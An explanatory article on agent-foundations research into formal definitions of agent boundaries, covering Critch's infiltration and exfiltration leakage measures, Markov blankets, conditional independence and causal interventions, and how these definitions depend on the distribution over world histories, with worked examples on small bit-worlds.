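# Formal Definitions of Agent Boundaries and Their Dependence on Distributions over World Histories

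## Random processes, histories and conditional independence

An agent boundary divides a system that perceives and acts from the surroundings it perceives and acts on. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety that tries to describe agents mathematically, have proposed several formal definitions of this boundary. The best known, from Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, measures how much information leaks past a system's inputs and outputs.

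These definitions all address the problem of what makes one part of a world a system with an inside and an outside. The problem arises because a complete description of a world, with the position of every particle and the laws by which the particles move, does not contain the word "agent".

A living cell illustrates what a definition of an agent boundary should pick out. A bacterium has an interior, a membrane and a surrounding fluid. Some things enter through the membrane's gates and ion channels, and others pierce it. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a post that retells Critch's proposal for newcomers, uses this contrast to explain what a boundary is for. A list of molecules does not distinguish these two kinds of entry, and neither does geometry alone, because in Critch's setting the parts of a system need not occupy distinct regions of space. The definitions instead use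 probability and information theory, and the rest of this section introduces the tools they share.

### World states and histories

Critch models the world as a random process in discrete time steps. A *world state* is a fully detailed description of the entire world at one step, not the simplified model an agent might have of it. A *transition rule* gives, for each state, the probability of each possible next state. An *initial distribution* gives the probability of each state at the start.

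A *world history*, or trajectory, is a complete sequence of states, one for each time step. The initial distribution and the transition rule together fix the probability of every history, by multiplication:

P(w₀, w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₀) × P(w₁ | w₀) × … × P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁)

Here P(w₁ | w₀) is the probability of state w₁ given that the previous state was w₀. The result is a probability distribution over histories, called the *trajectory distribution* and written φ.

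Suppose a world consists of a single bit, which flips with probability 0.1 at each step. If the bit always starts at 0, then over two steps the history 0, 0, 0 has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the histories 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1 have probability 0.09 each, and 0, 1, 0 has probability 0.01. If a fair coin decides the starting value instead, each of these probabilities halves, and the four histories obtained by swapping 0s and 1s have the same probabilities as the originals. The two cases have the same transition rule but different distributions φ over histories.

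The transition rule can also contain information that φ lacks. Suppose a bit never changes and starts at 0 with probability 1. Then φ assigns all the probability to the history 0, 0, 0, …, and doesn't determine what would have followed a 1. In general, φ determines the transition rule only on its *support*, the states to which it gives positive probability at some time.

A process built this way has the *Markov property*, which means that once the present state is given, the past does not change the probabilities of the future. In the flipping world with a fair start, the bits at steps 0 and 2 agree with probability 0.82, so the bit at step 0 helps predict the bit at step 2. But once the bit at step 1 is known, also knowing the bit at step 0 does not improve the prediction.

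The whole state of the world can have the Markov property even though a part of it may not. Suppose the world consists of two bits, initially set by two fair coin flips, which swap places at every step. The left-hand bit's present value doesn't help predict its next value, but its value one step earlier determines it exactly. The left-hand bit seems to have a memory because the right-hand bit holds its earlier value.

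Critch knowingly leaves out relativity, which has no single shared time, and quantum mechanics, in which amplitudes are more basic than probabilities. He does not think either omission makes the concept of a boundary useless.

### Entropy and mutual information

To measure how strongly one part of the world depends on another, Critch uses quantities from Claude Shannon's information theory. The basic one is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a variable X:

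H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since its outcome is rarely surprising, and a two-headed coin has 0.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

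If two clerks each record the result of the same fair coin toss, each record has 1 bit of entropy. The pair also has 1 bit, because the two records always match, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the clerks record tosses of two separate fair coins, the pair has 2 bits of entropy and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.

*Conditional mutual information*, I(X; Y | Z), is the information that X and Y still share once a third variable Z is known. It equals the mutual information of X and Y among the cases with a given value of Z, averaged over the values of Z according to their probabilities. The two clerks' records share 1 bit, but they share 0 bits given the coin toss, because someone who saw the toss learns nothing from either record.

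Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Suppose two fair coins are tossed independently and Z records whether they match. The coins have zero mutual information, but given Z, either coin determines the other, so their conditional mutual information is 1 bit. Anyone who holds part of the world fixed and looks for remaining dependence may therefore find dependence created by holding it fixed.

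In the flipping world with a fair start, adjacent bits have about 0.53 bits of mutual information, and bits two steps apart have about 0.32. Bits two steps apart have no mutual information conditional on the bit between them, as the Markov property requires.

Each of these quantities is defined only for a given probability distribution. If the clerks record the nine-in-ten coin, their two records share only 0.47 bits, and with the two-headed coin they share none, even though the clerks copy just as accurately in all three cases.

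When I(X; Y | Z) is zero, X and Y are *conditionally independent* given Z. Judea Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*, defines the relation directly:

P(x | y, z) = P(x | z) whenever P(y, z) > 0

In words, once Z is known, learning Y does not change the probability of any value of X. Because of the proviso at the end, combinations of y and z that never occur place no constraint on the relation, so a distribution with a small support can easily satisfy many independences.

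Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, use conditional independence to describe when one piece of information is relevant to another, given what a reasoner already knows. Unlike causal influence, conditional independence is symmetric, so if Y adds nothing about X given Z, then X adds nothing about Y given Z.

### Bayesian networks and Markov blankets

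A *Bayesian network* is a compact way to write down a distribution over many variables. It consists of a graph, with a node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes, and a table of probabilities for each node. Following the arrows can never lead back to the starting node. A variable's *parents* are the nodes with arrows into it, and the probability of any combination of values is the product of P(variable | its parents) over all the variables.

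Pearl's standard example has five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. The season has arrows to rain and to the sprinkler, both of these have arrows to wetness, and wetness has an arrow to slipperiness. The joint probability is then

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

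With four seasons and yes-or-no values for the rest, a full table would need 63 independent numbers. The network needs 17.

To build such a network, we put the variables in some order, find for each one a minimal set of predecessors given which it is independent of its other predecessors, and draw arrows to it from that set. This works for every ordering, even one that begins with slipperiness and ends with wetness, though the graph may have more arrows. So an arrow in a Bayesian network need not stand for a cause. The histories on the previous pages form a simple network of this type, a chain in which each world state's only parent is the state before it.

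Pearl introduced the term *Markov blanket* in 1988. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, describes a node's blanket, in its original sense, as the minimal set of nodes that makes the node conditionally independent of all the others in the network. The blanket consists of the node's parents, its children (the nodes to which it sends arrows) and its children's other parents. The sprinkler's blanket consists of the season, the wetness of the pavement, and rain.

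Rain is in that list even though no arrow connects it to the sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler are independent given the season, but they become dependent once we also know that the pavement is wet, because learning that it did not rain then makes it more likely that the sprinkler was running. This is the same effect as in the matching coins example. The list must therefore include rain to shield the sprinkler from the rest of the network. Slipperiness can be left out because it adds no information about the sprinkler once the wetness is known.

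The definition of a Markov blanket extends from one variable to a group. *Two generalizations of Markov blankets* (Cohen and Parmentier, 2019) defines the blanket of a random vector B as the minimal set of variables given which B is independent of all the remaining ones. Some authors drop the minimality requirement and call any set that satisfies this independence condition a blanket.

A variable can also have more than one minimal blanket. Suppose three clerks record the same coin toss, and the three records are the only variables. The first record is independent of the third given the second, and independent of the second given the third. The second and third records are therefore each a minimal blanket for the first. This happens because the records are exact copies. If every combination of values has positive probability, each variable's minimal blanket is unique.

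This definition does not involve insides, outsides or organisms. Bruineberg and colleagues call Markov blankets in this sense "Pearl blankets" to distinguish them from the later use of Markov blankets as the boundaries of living things. They call the later kind "Friston blankets", after the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

### Conditioning and intervening

A conditional independence is a fact about a distribution, while a causal claim is about what would happen if someone changed a variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an *intervention* as a process that sets a variable's value by overriding its usual causes, without interfering with the processes that govern the other variables. Pearl writes do(X = x) for this, to distinguish it from observing that X = x.

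In the sprinkler example, someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns the sprinkler on can infer neither. To calculate the effect of turning it on, Pearl deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler, drops the factor P(sprinkler | season) from the product, and leaves the other factors unchanged. This step requires a network whose arrows represent causes, so that each factor describes a mechanism that would stay the same if the others changed.

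The encyclopedia gives a numerical example. A woman has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on migraines.

- *Observation.* Given that she has eaten a banana, the probability of a deficiency rises from 0.2 to about 0.69, and the probability of a migraine is about 0.65. Without a banana it is about 0.12.
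- *Intervention.* If someone makes her eat a banana, the deficiency stays at 0.2, and the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If someone stops her from eating one, it is again 0.26.

So two variables can be strongly dependent even when neither affects the other. Variables can also be independent when one does affect the other, for example if X raises Z along one path and lowers it by exactly the same amount along another. Such exact cancellation requires finely tuned numbers. The encyclopedia treats the assumption that it does not occur as a methodological rule, because nothing in the concept of causation excludes such cancellation.

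Conditional independences often don't even determine the direction of the arrows in a causal graph. Suppose that X, Y and Z are pairwise dependent, but X and Z are independent given Y. Three causal graphs fit this pattern equally well: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z, and X ← Y → Z. Intervening on Y changes only Z in the first graph, only X in the second, and both in the third. Pearl concludes more generally that a joint distribution alone, even a fully specified one, is not enough to deduce the effects of interventions.

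World histories also record the order of events, and a later event cannot cause an earlier one. The encyclopedia reports a theorem of Pearl's that the whole causal graph can be recovered from the distribution and the time order. The theorem assumes that every combination of values has positive probability, that no common causes are missing from the list of variables, and that the distribution fits the true graph but would stop fitting if any arrow were removed. Pearl nevertheless classes time-indexed distributions as statistical, though he grants that they are a borderline case. He makes no assumption about whether unmeasured variables are present, and without one, these distributions leave most questions about the effects of a policy unanswered.

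## A boundary defined by what leaks past inputs and outputs

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, which appeared in 2022, Critch defines a living system by four conditions:

- It is a part of the world.
- It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior from the rest of the world. Critch calls the interior the *viscera*.
- Some features of the boundary carry influence outward, and others carry it inward.
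- The boundary and the viscera together make decisions that keep all four conditions true.

His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. He prefers "living system" to "agent" because many living systems are not very agentic, even when they have preferences in a meaningful sense. He turns the conditions on the boundary into two measures of leakage. He turns the condition on decisions into a test of how well a rule predicts what the system does.

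### Four parts of the world state

Critch re-describes each world state as a combination of four parts:

- V, the viscera, is the state of the interior.
- A, the active boundary, consists of the boundary features that the viscera mainly control. These are the system's outputs, or actions.
- P, the passive boundary, consists of the boundary features that the environment mainly controls. These are its inputs, or perceptions.
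- E, the environment, is everything else.

For a bacterium, V might be its internal chemistry, A the motion of its flagella, P the state of its surface receptors, and E the surrounding fluid and the rest of the universe. Together the four parts make up the full world state.

The re-description, or *factorization*, must be a one-to-one correspondence, so that it loses no information and repeats none. In a world of two bits, x and y, the pair (x, x AND y) is not a factorization, because it does not reveal y when x is 0. The triple (x, y, x XOR y) isn't one either. Its last entry is 1 when x and y differ and 0 when they match, so the first two entries determine it, and only four of the eight combinations can occur. The pair (x, x XOR y) is a factorization, because it determines y and all four of its combinations can occur.

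In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, compares two ways to draw a boundary. One is to sort a world's objects, such as its atoms, into those inside and those outside. The other is to factor the set of the world's possible states. Every sorting of objects gives a factorization of states, but some factorizations, such as the pair (x, x XOR y), don't follow the lines between objects. Garrabrant considers factorization more basic, because a gene, a meme or an algorithm does not come with a list of objects to sort. Critch replied that his own concept of a boundary should cover such cases too. Social boundaries, for example, are often easier to describe in a more abstract space than in terms of particles.

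### The missing arrows

The next state of each of the four parts could depend on the present state of all four, which gives sixteen possible arrows from one time step to the next. Critch's causal diagram leaves out four of them. In the table, a prime marks the next step.

| Present part | V′ | A′ | P′ | E′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | allowed | allowed | missing | missing |
| A | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
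| P | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| E | missing | missing | allowed | allowed |

The environment can therefore affect the viscera only through the inputs, and the viscera can affect the environment only through the outputs. Either path takes at least two steps. A commenter on the post noted that when two such systems, Alice and Bob, communicate, the quickest reply takes three steps. It passes from Alice's outputs to Bob's inputs, then to Bob's outputs, then to Alice's inputs. In a model where both act at once and then both observe, a reply could arrive within a single step.

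Critch expects real systems to fit this diagram only approximately. He measures the misfit with two quantities, both relative to a trajectory distribution φ:

Infil(φ) = Agg over t of I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

Exfil(φ) = Agg over t of I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

*Infiltration* at one step is the number of bits the environment reveals about the next viscera and outputs to someone who already knows the present viscera, outputs and inputs. *Exfiltration* is the number of bits the viscera reveal about the next inputs and environment to someone who already knows the present outputs, inputs and environment.

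The formula for infiltration takes V′ and A′ together because some leaks are visible only when the two are combined. Suppose V′ is a fresh coin toss and A′ is that toss XOR E. Neither V′ nor A′ alone reveals anything about E, but together they determine it.

Agg is a function that combines the values from all time steps, such as an average, a discounted average or a maximum. The choice matters for rare leaks. If 1 bit leaks at only one of a hundred steps, the average is 0.01 bits and the maximum is 1 bit.

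Critch says a system has a perfect information boundary when infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. He calls the general case an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because influence flows in and out through separate channels, whereas an ordinary Markov blanket is symmetric between the two sides. Garrabrant commented that he had been thinking of boundaries as symmetric, and that he realized from the post how important a mistake this was.

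### A world of four bits

Take a world in which V, A, P and E are one bit each. A, P and E never change, and V follows the rule V′ = V XOR E. The bit E acts like a switch outside the system: V flips at every step if E is 1 and stays the same if E is 0. At the start, A and P are 0, and two independent fair coin tosses set V and E. Four cases are then equally likely:

| V | E | V′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
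| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

To calculate the leaks, it helps to write conditional mutual information as a drop in uncertainty:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Here H(X | Z) is the average entropy that X still has for someone who knows Z.

Someone who knows V, A and P has 1 bit of uncertainty about V′ and none about A′, which is always 0. Someone who also knows E has no uncertainty about either, so infiltration is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Someone who knows A, P and E can predict P′ and E′ exactly, because neither bit changes. Knowing V as well can't improve that prediction, so exfiltration is 0.

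After one step, V is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 and still independent of E, so the same calculation applies at every later step. Infiltration is therefore 1 bit whether Agg is an average or a maximum.

E holds only 1 bit in total, so the infiltration at each step is the same bit counted again. Anyone who recorded V at two successive steps could work out that bit, but infiltration is conditional only on the system's present state, and the present V contains no record of the previous V.

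The result changes if the switch acts through the inputs. Let P′ = E and V′ = V XOR P, with everything else as before. The switch still makes V flip, starting one step later. Now V, A and P determine V′ and A′, and E determines P′ and E′, so both leaks are zero. The leaks can also change when only the starting distribution differs.

Infiltration has a precursor in theoretical biology. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) wanted a procedure for detecting biological individuals in measurements without assuming beforehand what they are. They divide a world into a system S and an environment E and calculate I(S′; E | S), the information the environment provides about the system's next state beyond what the system's present state already provides. The system is *informationally closed* if this quantity is zero.

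With S = V, the original four-bit world also scores 1 bit on this measure. The version with a working input still scores 1 bit from the second step on, because this measure counts all influence from outside V against closure, whereas Critch's excludes influence that arrives through P.

Krakauer and colleagues also give XOR as the standard example of a next state that depends jointly on the system and the environment. As with the two matching coins, the dependence between E and V′ appears only when V is known.

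### Decision rules and description error

The world's transition rule gives the probabilities of V′ and A′ from all four parts of the present state. A *decision rule*, r, is a function that gives probabilities for V′ and A′ from V, A and P alone, without E. It can involve any amount of computation. In one of Critch's examples, the system updates its beliefs on its inputs and then picks an action with roughly the highest expected utility.

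The counterpart for the outside is a *situation rule*, which gives probabilities for P′ and E′ from A, P and E.

Critch then introduces a *description error*, which measures how badly a decision rule predicts the system. A low error doesn't mean the decisions are good. For example, if a moth reliably flies into flames, a rule that sends it into flames has a low error.

One of his two examples of a description error is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a true distribution p and a predicted distribution q:

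D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

*A space of goals* (2021) explains this divergence as the extra information needed to encode outcomes using an assumed distribution instead of the correct one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. The description error of r is the average divergence between the true transition probabilities and those of r, weighting present states by φ.

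With this choice of error, infiltration and decision rules turn out to be closely connected. *The smallest error that any decision rule can achieve at a given step equals the infiltration at that step.* To prove this, write x for the present (v, a, p) and y for the next (v′, a′). Let m be the rule that averages over the unknown environment:

m(y | x) = Σ φ(e | x) P(y | x, e), summed over e

The error of any rule r is the average of log₂ [P(y | x, e) / r(y | x)]. Multiplying and dividing by m(y | x) inside the logarithm splits it in two:

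error of r = average of log₂ [P(y | x, e) / m(y | x)] + average of log₂ [m(y | x) / r(y | x)]

The average containing P and m is the conditional mutual information I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P), which is the infiltration. It does not depend on r, so no choice of rule can reduce it. The average containing m and r is the KL divergence of r from m, averaged over x. It is zero when r = m and positive when r differs from m at any x that occurs. So m is the best rule, and its error equals the infiltration.

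*Dynamical-VAE-based Hindsight to Learn the Causal Dynamics of Factored-POMDPs* (2024) uses the same identity between conditional mutual information and expected KL divergence to measure how much one variable of a system reveals about the next value of another.

In the four-bit world, m assigns probability ½ to each value of V′ and predicts that A′ is 0. Its error is log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit, which matches the infiltration. A rule that assigns probability 0.9 to V staying the same has an error of about 1.74 bits. A rule that assigns probability 1 to V staying the same has an infinite error, because half the time it assigns probability 0 to what happens.

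Critch draws a weaker conclusion, that a rule with zero error at every step implies zero infiltration. For KL errors, the identity extends this to imperfect rules. If some rule has an average error of 0.05 bits, the average infiltration is at most 0.05 bits. However, a single rule used at every step can have a larger average error than the average infiltration, because the best rule m depends on how likely each environment is given the system's present state, and these probabilities may change from step to step.

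Critch's other example is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It requires defining a distance between states. If the values 0 and 1 are one unit apart, then in the four-bit world every rule that predicts A′ = 0 has an error of ½, whatever probabilities it gives V′. The leak still rules out a perfect description, but the error no longer equals the infiltration in bits.

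Critch's KL example also does not fully meet his general assumption that the description error is zero exactly when r matches the transition rule for every combination of v, a, p and e. An average KL divergence has this property only if φ gives every combination a positive probability. In the four-bit world, A and P are always 0, so r could contain any probabilities for the cases where A or P is 1 without changing the error.

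Even a perfect decision rule and a perfect situation rule do not guarantee full separation. Suppose a single fresh coin toss sets both V′ and E′ at every step, while A and P stay at 0. Past values do not help predict the toss, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, yet V and E match at every step after the start. Excluding such shared noise would also require (V′, A′) and (P′, E′) to be independent given the whole present state.

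### Self-perpetuation

The definition's fourth condition is that the system's decisions preserve the system. To express this, Critch combines the description errors over a time interval and calls r a *good fit* for the interval if the combined error is small.

A good fit requires the boundary to stay mostly intact, since a large infiltration would force a large error, and it requires that the system's own states and actions not make r invalid later. For example, a bacterium might release an enzyme that dissolves its own membrane. A rule might predict the release perfectly, but once the membrane dissolves, the fluid acts directly on what used to be the interior, and no rule without E among its arguments predicts well. The rule therefore fits the interval before the membrane dissolves but not an interval that includes the aftermath.

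The condition is deliberately circular, because a system survives as a follower of r only if following r keeps r an accurate description of the system. Critch includes it because systems that act to perpetuate themselves last longer and so are more common in the world. The environment has a matching condition. If a situation rule remains a good fit, the surroundings it describes are sufficiently hospitable, which Critch suggests as a definition of a niche.

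He does not treat every boundary crossing as a violation. In his example, two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, open their boundaries to exchange DNA. If Alex lets Bailey's decision rule operate and that rule leads Bailey to open up, the exchange respects Bailey's boundary even though material crosses it. So measuring infiltration is not enough to determine whether anyone has violated a boundary.

### Factorizations that leak nothing

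Some factorizations score zero for reasons unrelated to living systems. If P contains the whole world, then V, A and E each have only one possible state and carry no information, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. The same happens if V or E contains the whole world.

One might exclude these cases by requiring every part to have at least two possible states. But the four-bit world still allows a perfect score. Relabel its bits as follows:

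| Original bit | New role |
|---|---|
| A (always 0) | viscera |
| P (always 0) | outputs |
| V (flips when E is 1) | inputs |
| E (the switch) | environment |

The new viscera are a single bit, and neither that bit nor the output ever changes. The environment therefore carries no information about them, and the viscera have no effect on anything, so both leaks are zero. The original division of the same world had an infiltration of 1 bit.

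The formal version of the self-perpetuation condition does not exclude the frozen system either. The decision rule "everything inside stays as it is" predicts it perfectly over any interval. Critch does ask in words for a decision-making process, but he does not specify which rules are allowed. A commenter on *Boundaries vs Frames* describes Critch's concept as a necessary condition for identifying an agent, and the examples above support that reading. High leakage can count against a proposed boundary, but low leakage does not show that there is an agent inside.

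Researchers on informational closure met the same difficulty. Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2019), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, call closure *trivial* when the system and the environment are entirely independent. To measure the non-trivial kind, they subtract the leak from the total information that the environment has about the system's next state:

I(S′; E) − I(S′; E | S)

A frozen bit scores 0 on this measure, and V in the original four-bit world scores 0 − 1 = −1 bit. A system can score high only if its own state already contains information about what the environment will do to it.

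This excludes frozen systems but still admits some unlikely candidates. Chang and colleagues point out that a system can score well by copying its sensory values if those values are predictable. Suppose an outside clock alternates between 0 and 1, starting at a value chosen by a fair coin toss, and S always shows the clock's previous value. The present S then determines the next S, so nothing leaks, and S scores 1 bit even though it only copies the clock.

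Krakauer and colleagues instead enlarge the system one variable at a time and check whether it becomes better at predicting its own future, as measured by I(S′; S). This quantity never falls as the system grows, so maximizing it would favor the whole world. They therefore stop when further additions bring no improvement. In the four-bit world, V alone scores 0 bits. Adding the switch E raises the score to 2 bits, and adding the two constant bits changes nothing, so their procedure places the switch inside the individual. Critch's approach would also allow the leak to be removed by classifying the switch as an input.

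### Dividing the boundary into inputs and outputs

In the comments on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Garrabrant objected mainly to its division of the boundary into A and P. He suggested defining the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flow from the viscera, and the perceptive part as the smallest that contains all the flow from the environment. Together these would cover the boundary, but they might overlap. He also considered defining them by where the agent thinks its interventions and perceptions are located, which might leave some of the boundary in neither part.

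Critch answered that his description already allows for mixed features, since the viscera need only be the *main* influence on A, and the environment the main influence on P. He proposed using the *Shapley value* to determine how much V and E each control a given fine-grained boundary feature. Each feature would then go to exactly one of A or P. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint result among contributors by averaging what each one adds over all the orders in which they could join.

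Garrabrant conceded that he had been responding to an older draft, but he kept a narrower objection. He wrote that one can force every feature into A or P by definition, but the resulting categories may not be natural, because some features will seem to be under the control of both sides or of neither. He stressed that he wished the model were slightly different but was not claiming that anything in it was mistaken.

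A small calculation makes his concern concrete. Critch does not specify what the Shapley value should divide, but mutual information is a natural candidate. The share of V in a boundary feature b′ is then the average of what V reveals about b′ on its own and what it adds for someone who already knows E:

share of V = ½ [I(b′; V) + I(b′; V | E)]

The share of E follows by swapping V and E. For one-bit features, with V and E each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the shares are:

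| How b′ arises | Relation of V and E | Share of V | Share of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies V | independent | 1 | 0 |
| V XOR E | independent | ½ | ½ |
| fresh coin toss | independent | 0 | 0 |
| copies V | always equal | ½ | ½ |

Both sides jointly control the XOR feature and neither controls the coin toss, and in both cases the shares are tied. An arbitrary tie-breaking rule would still put each feature in A or P, but it would not make the category more natural. The two features that copy V have the same mechanism and differ only in how V and E are distributed. If the shares are shares of information, whether a feature counts as an output can therefore depend on φ, just as the leaks do.

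Garrabrant also questioned whether the boundary should be a separate piece. He regards it as part of both the agent and the environment, and *Boundaries vs Frames* illustrates this with continuous functions on a space. The agent's state is a function on a closed region, and the environment's state is a function on the region's edge and everything outside the region. The two functions must agree on the edge, which belongs to both domains. Once the values on the edge are fixed, any compatible state of the inside can occur with any compatible state of the outside. The edge therefore screens the two sides from each other in terms of what is possible, without reference to probabilities.

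## Why one history cannot fix a boundary

Critch's two leaks depend on the trajectory distribution φ, which can put all its probability on a single history. In that case, both leaks are zero for every factorization of the world into four parts, so every such factorization has a perfect information boundary.

The notation in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* allows a starting distribution that puts all the probability on one world state. If the transition rule is also deterministic, only one history can follow.

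### The proof

Suppose φ gives probability 1 to one history. At each step the world state has only one possible value, so its entropy is 0. V, A, P and E are functions of the world state, so they also have zero entropy, whichever factorization we choose. Infiltration cannot exceed the uncertainty about the next viscera and outputs:

I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P) ≤ H(V′, A′) = 0

The same argument applies to exfiltration, with P′ and E′ in place of V′ and A′. Every step contributes 0, so the average and the maximum over time are also 0.

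In the four-bit world from the previous section, E never changes and V′ = V XOR E. If V starts at 0 and E at 1, V runs through 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, because E makes it flip at every step. But anyone who knows φ can already predict every value of V, so learning E adds no information. All 24 ways of assigning the four bits to the four roles score zero. Similarly, a single history in which a bacterium's membrane bursts gets the same score as one in which the membrane holds.

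Distributions that put nearly all their probability on one history have almost the same problem. Neither leak can exceed the entropy of the present world state, so if that state is nearly certain, even the worst boundary leaks very little.

Ordinary Markov blankets behave the same way. Once we know the value of every variable, no variable carries further information about another, so any set of variables counts as a blanket, including the empty set. A blanket is informative only relative to a model in which some of the values are uncertain.

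### Getting a distribution from one long run

A single history can still contain evidence of a leak if we treat its time steps as repeated samples. Change the four-bit world so that E alternates between 1 and 0, and start V at 0:

| Step | V | E | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern then repeats. If we pick one of these steps at random, all four combinations of V and E are equally likely, and the infiltration is 1 bit. If we compute it separately at each step, as in Critch's formula, it is 0.

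Critch's decision rules do some of this pooling, because one rule has to fit every step. Here V = 0 leads sometimes to 1 and sometimes to 0, so the best fixed rule gives each a probability of ½ and has an average error of 1 bit. This evidence disappears if the viscera also contain a step counter, because no state of the system then occurs twice, and a rule that lists what follows each state fits the history perfectly.

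Pooling also fails if the environment doesn't vary. In the original world, with E fixed at 1, V flips at every step and the pooled leak is still 0.

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated chemical spots that grow, divide and die, and tested whether the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge screens its inside from its outside. The simulated world is deterministic, so he had to obtain a distribution, which he did in two ways. He made 1,000 copies of a settled pattern, added slightly different noise to each, and let them evolve for 3,000 steps without further noise. He also pooled 96,315 observations of spots from 500 snapshots of one long run.

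After Pearson controlled for the flow, the correlation between inside and outside was about −0.18 in the copies and −0.19 in the single long run. He treats the agreement as weak, informal support for *ergodicity*, the assumption that frequencies over one long run match the probabilities in the underlying distribution. He says he cannot prove it.

Another way to avoid needing a distribution is to replace Shannon's measure of information. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that Shannon information requires a probability distribution, while algorithmic information applies to individual sequences. The *algorithmic complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They use algorithmic complexity to measure how well an agent keeps adapting, but it could also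 be used to measure leaks.

Suppose E takes a new value at every step, with no pattern, for n steps. The shortest program that outputs the record of V is about n bits long. If the program receives the record of E as an input, it can be very short, because it only has to apply XOR repeatedly. The difference is about 1 bit per step, and we can define it for a single history. However, algorithmic complexity depends on the programming language, up to a constant that can matter for short records. Also, no program can compute it for every sequence.

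### One transition rule, many verdicts

Return to the original rule, with E constant, and let E be 1 with probability p. V still starts as an independent fair coin toss, and A and P are still 0. For someone who knows V, the uncertainty about V′ is exactly the uncertainty about E:

infiltration = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

As before, the infiltration is the same at every step. It is 1 bit when p is 0.5, but only 0.081 bits when p is 0.01.

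If V starts at 0 instead, it carries no information about E at the first step, and V′ equals E, so the infiltration is the same as before. At the second step V already equals E. Anyone who knows V therefore also knows E and can predict that V will return to 0, so the infiltration is 0. The world is then back in its starting state, so the infiltration alternates between its earlier value and 0.

A different starting distribution removes the leak. Let V and E again be independent fair coin tosses, but let A start as a copy of E. A never changes, so it always reveals E, and infiltration is 0 at every step even though E still determines whether V flips.

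| Start of V | Start of A | p | Infiltration at successive steps | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin toss | 0 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 | 1 |
| coin toss | 0 | 0.1 | 0.469, 0.469, … | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| coin toss | 0 | 0.01 | 0.081, 0.081, … | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| coin toss | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.081, 0, 0.081, 0, … | 0.040 | 0.081 |
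| coin toss | copy of E | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 0 |

Exfiltration is 0 in every row, because P and E never change.

*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) describes a general problem, of which the last row is an instance. If X is a copy of Z, the conditional mutual information of X and Y given Z is zero, however strongly X influences Y. We would get the same φ if V responded to A instead of E, so we cannot tell from φ alone which of them makes V flip.

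### Rare breaches and states that never occur

When p is 0.01, the environment controls V completely in one history out of a hundred. In those histories, the first flip carries log₂(1 / 0.01) ≈ 6.64 bits of surprise for someone who knows only V. Infiltration averages over all histories, so these contribute 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.0664 bits. The others contribute about 0.0144 bits, which brings the total to about 0.081 bits.

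Using a maximum for Agg doesn't help detect a leak that occurs in only one history in a hundred, because Agg compares time steps, not histories. The maximum would pick out a leak that occurs at one step in a hundred.

Infiltration can also fail to detect a breach because the breach always happens. When p is 1, E makes V flip at every step of every history, yet infiltration is 0. Infiltration measures how much the environment's effect on the system varies under φ, beyond what the system's present state already reveals, rather than how large that effect is.

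Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, distinguish *factual influence*, which depends on how often each value of the cause occurs, from *potential influence*, which does not. They imagine a city with very few smokers where smoking always causes lung cancer. The factual influence of smoking on cancer there is small, but its potential influence is very high. Infiltration measures factual influence.

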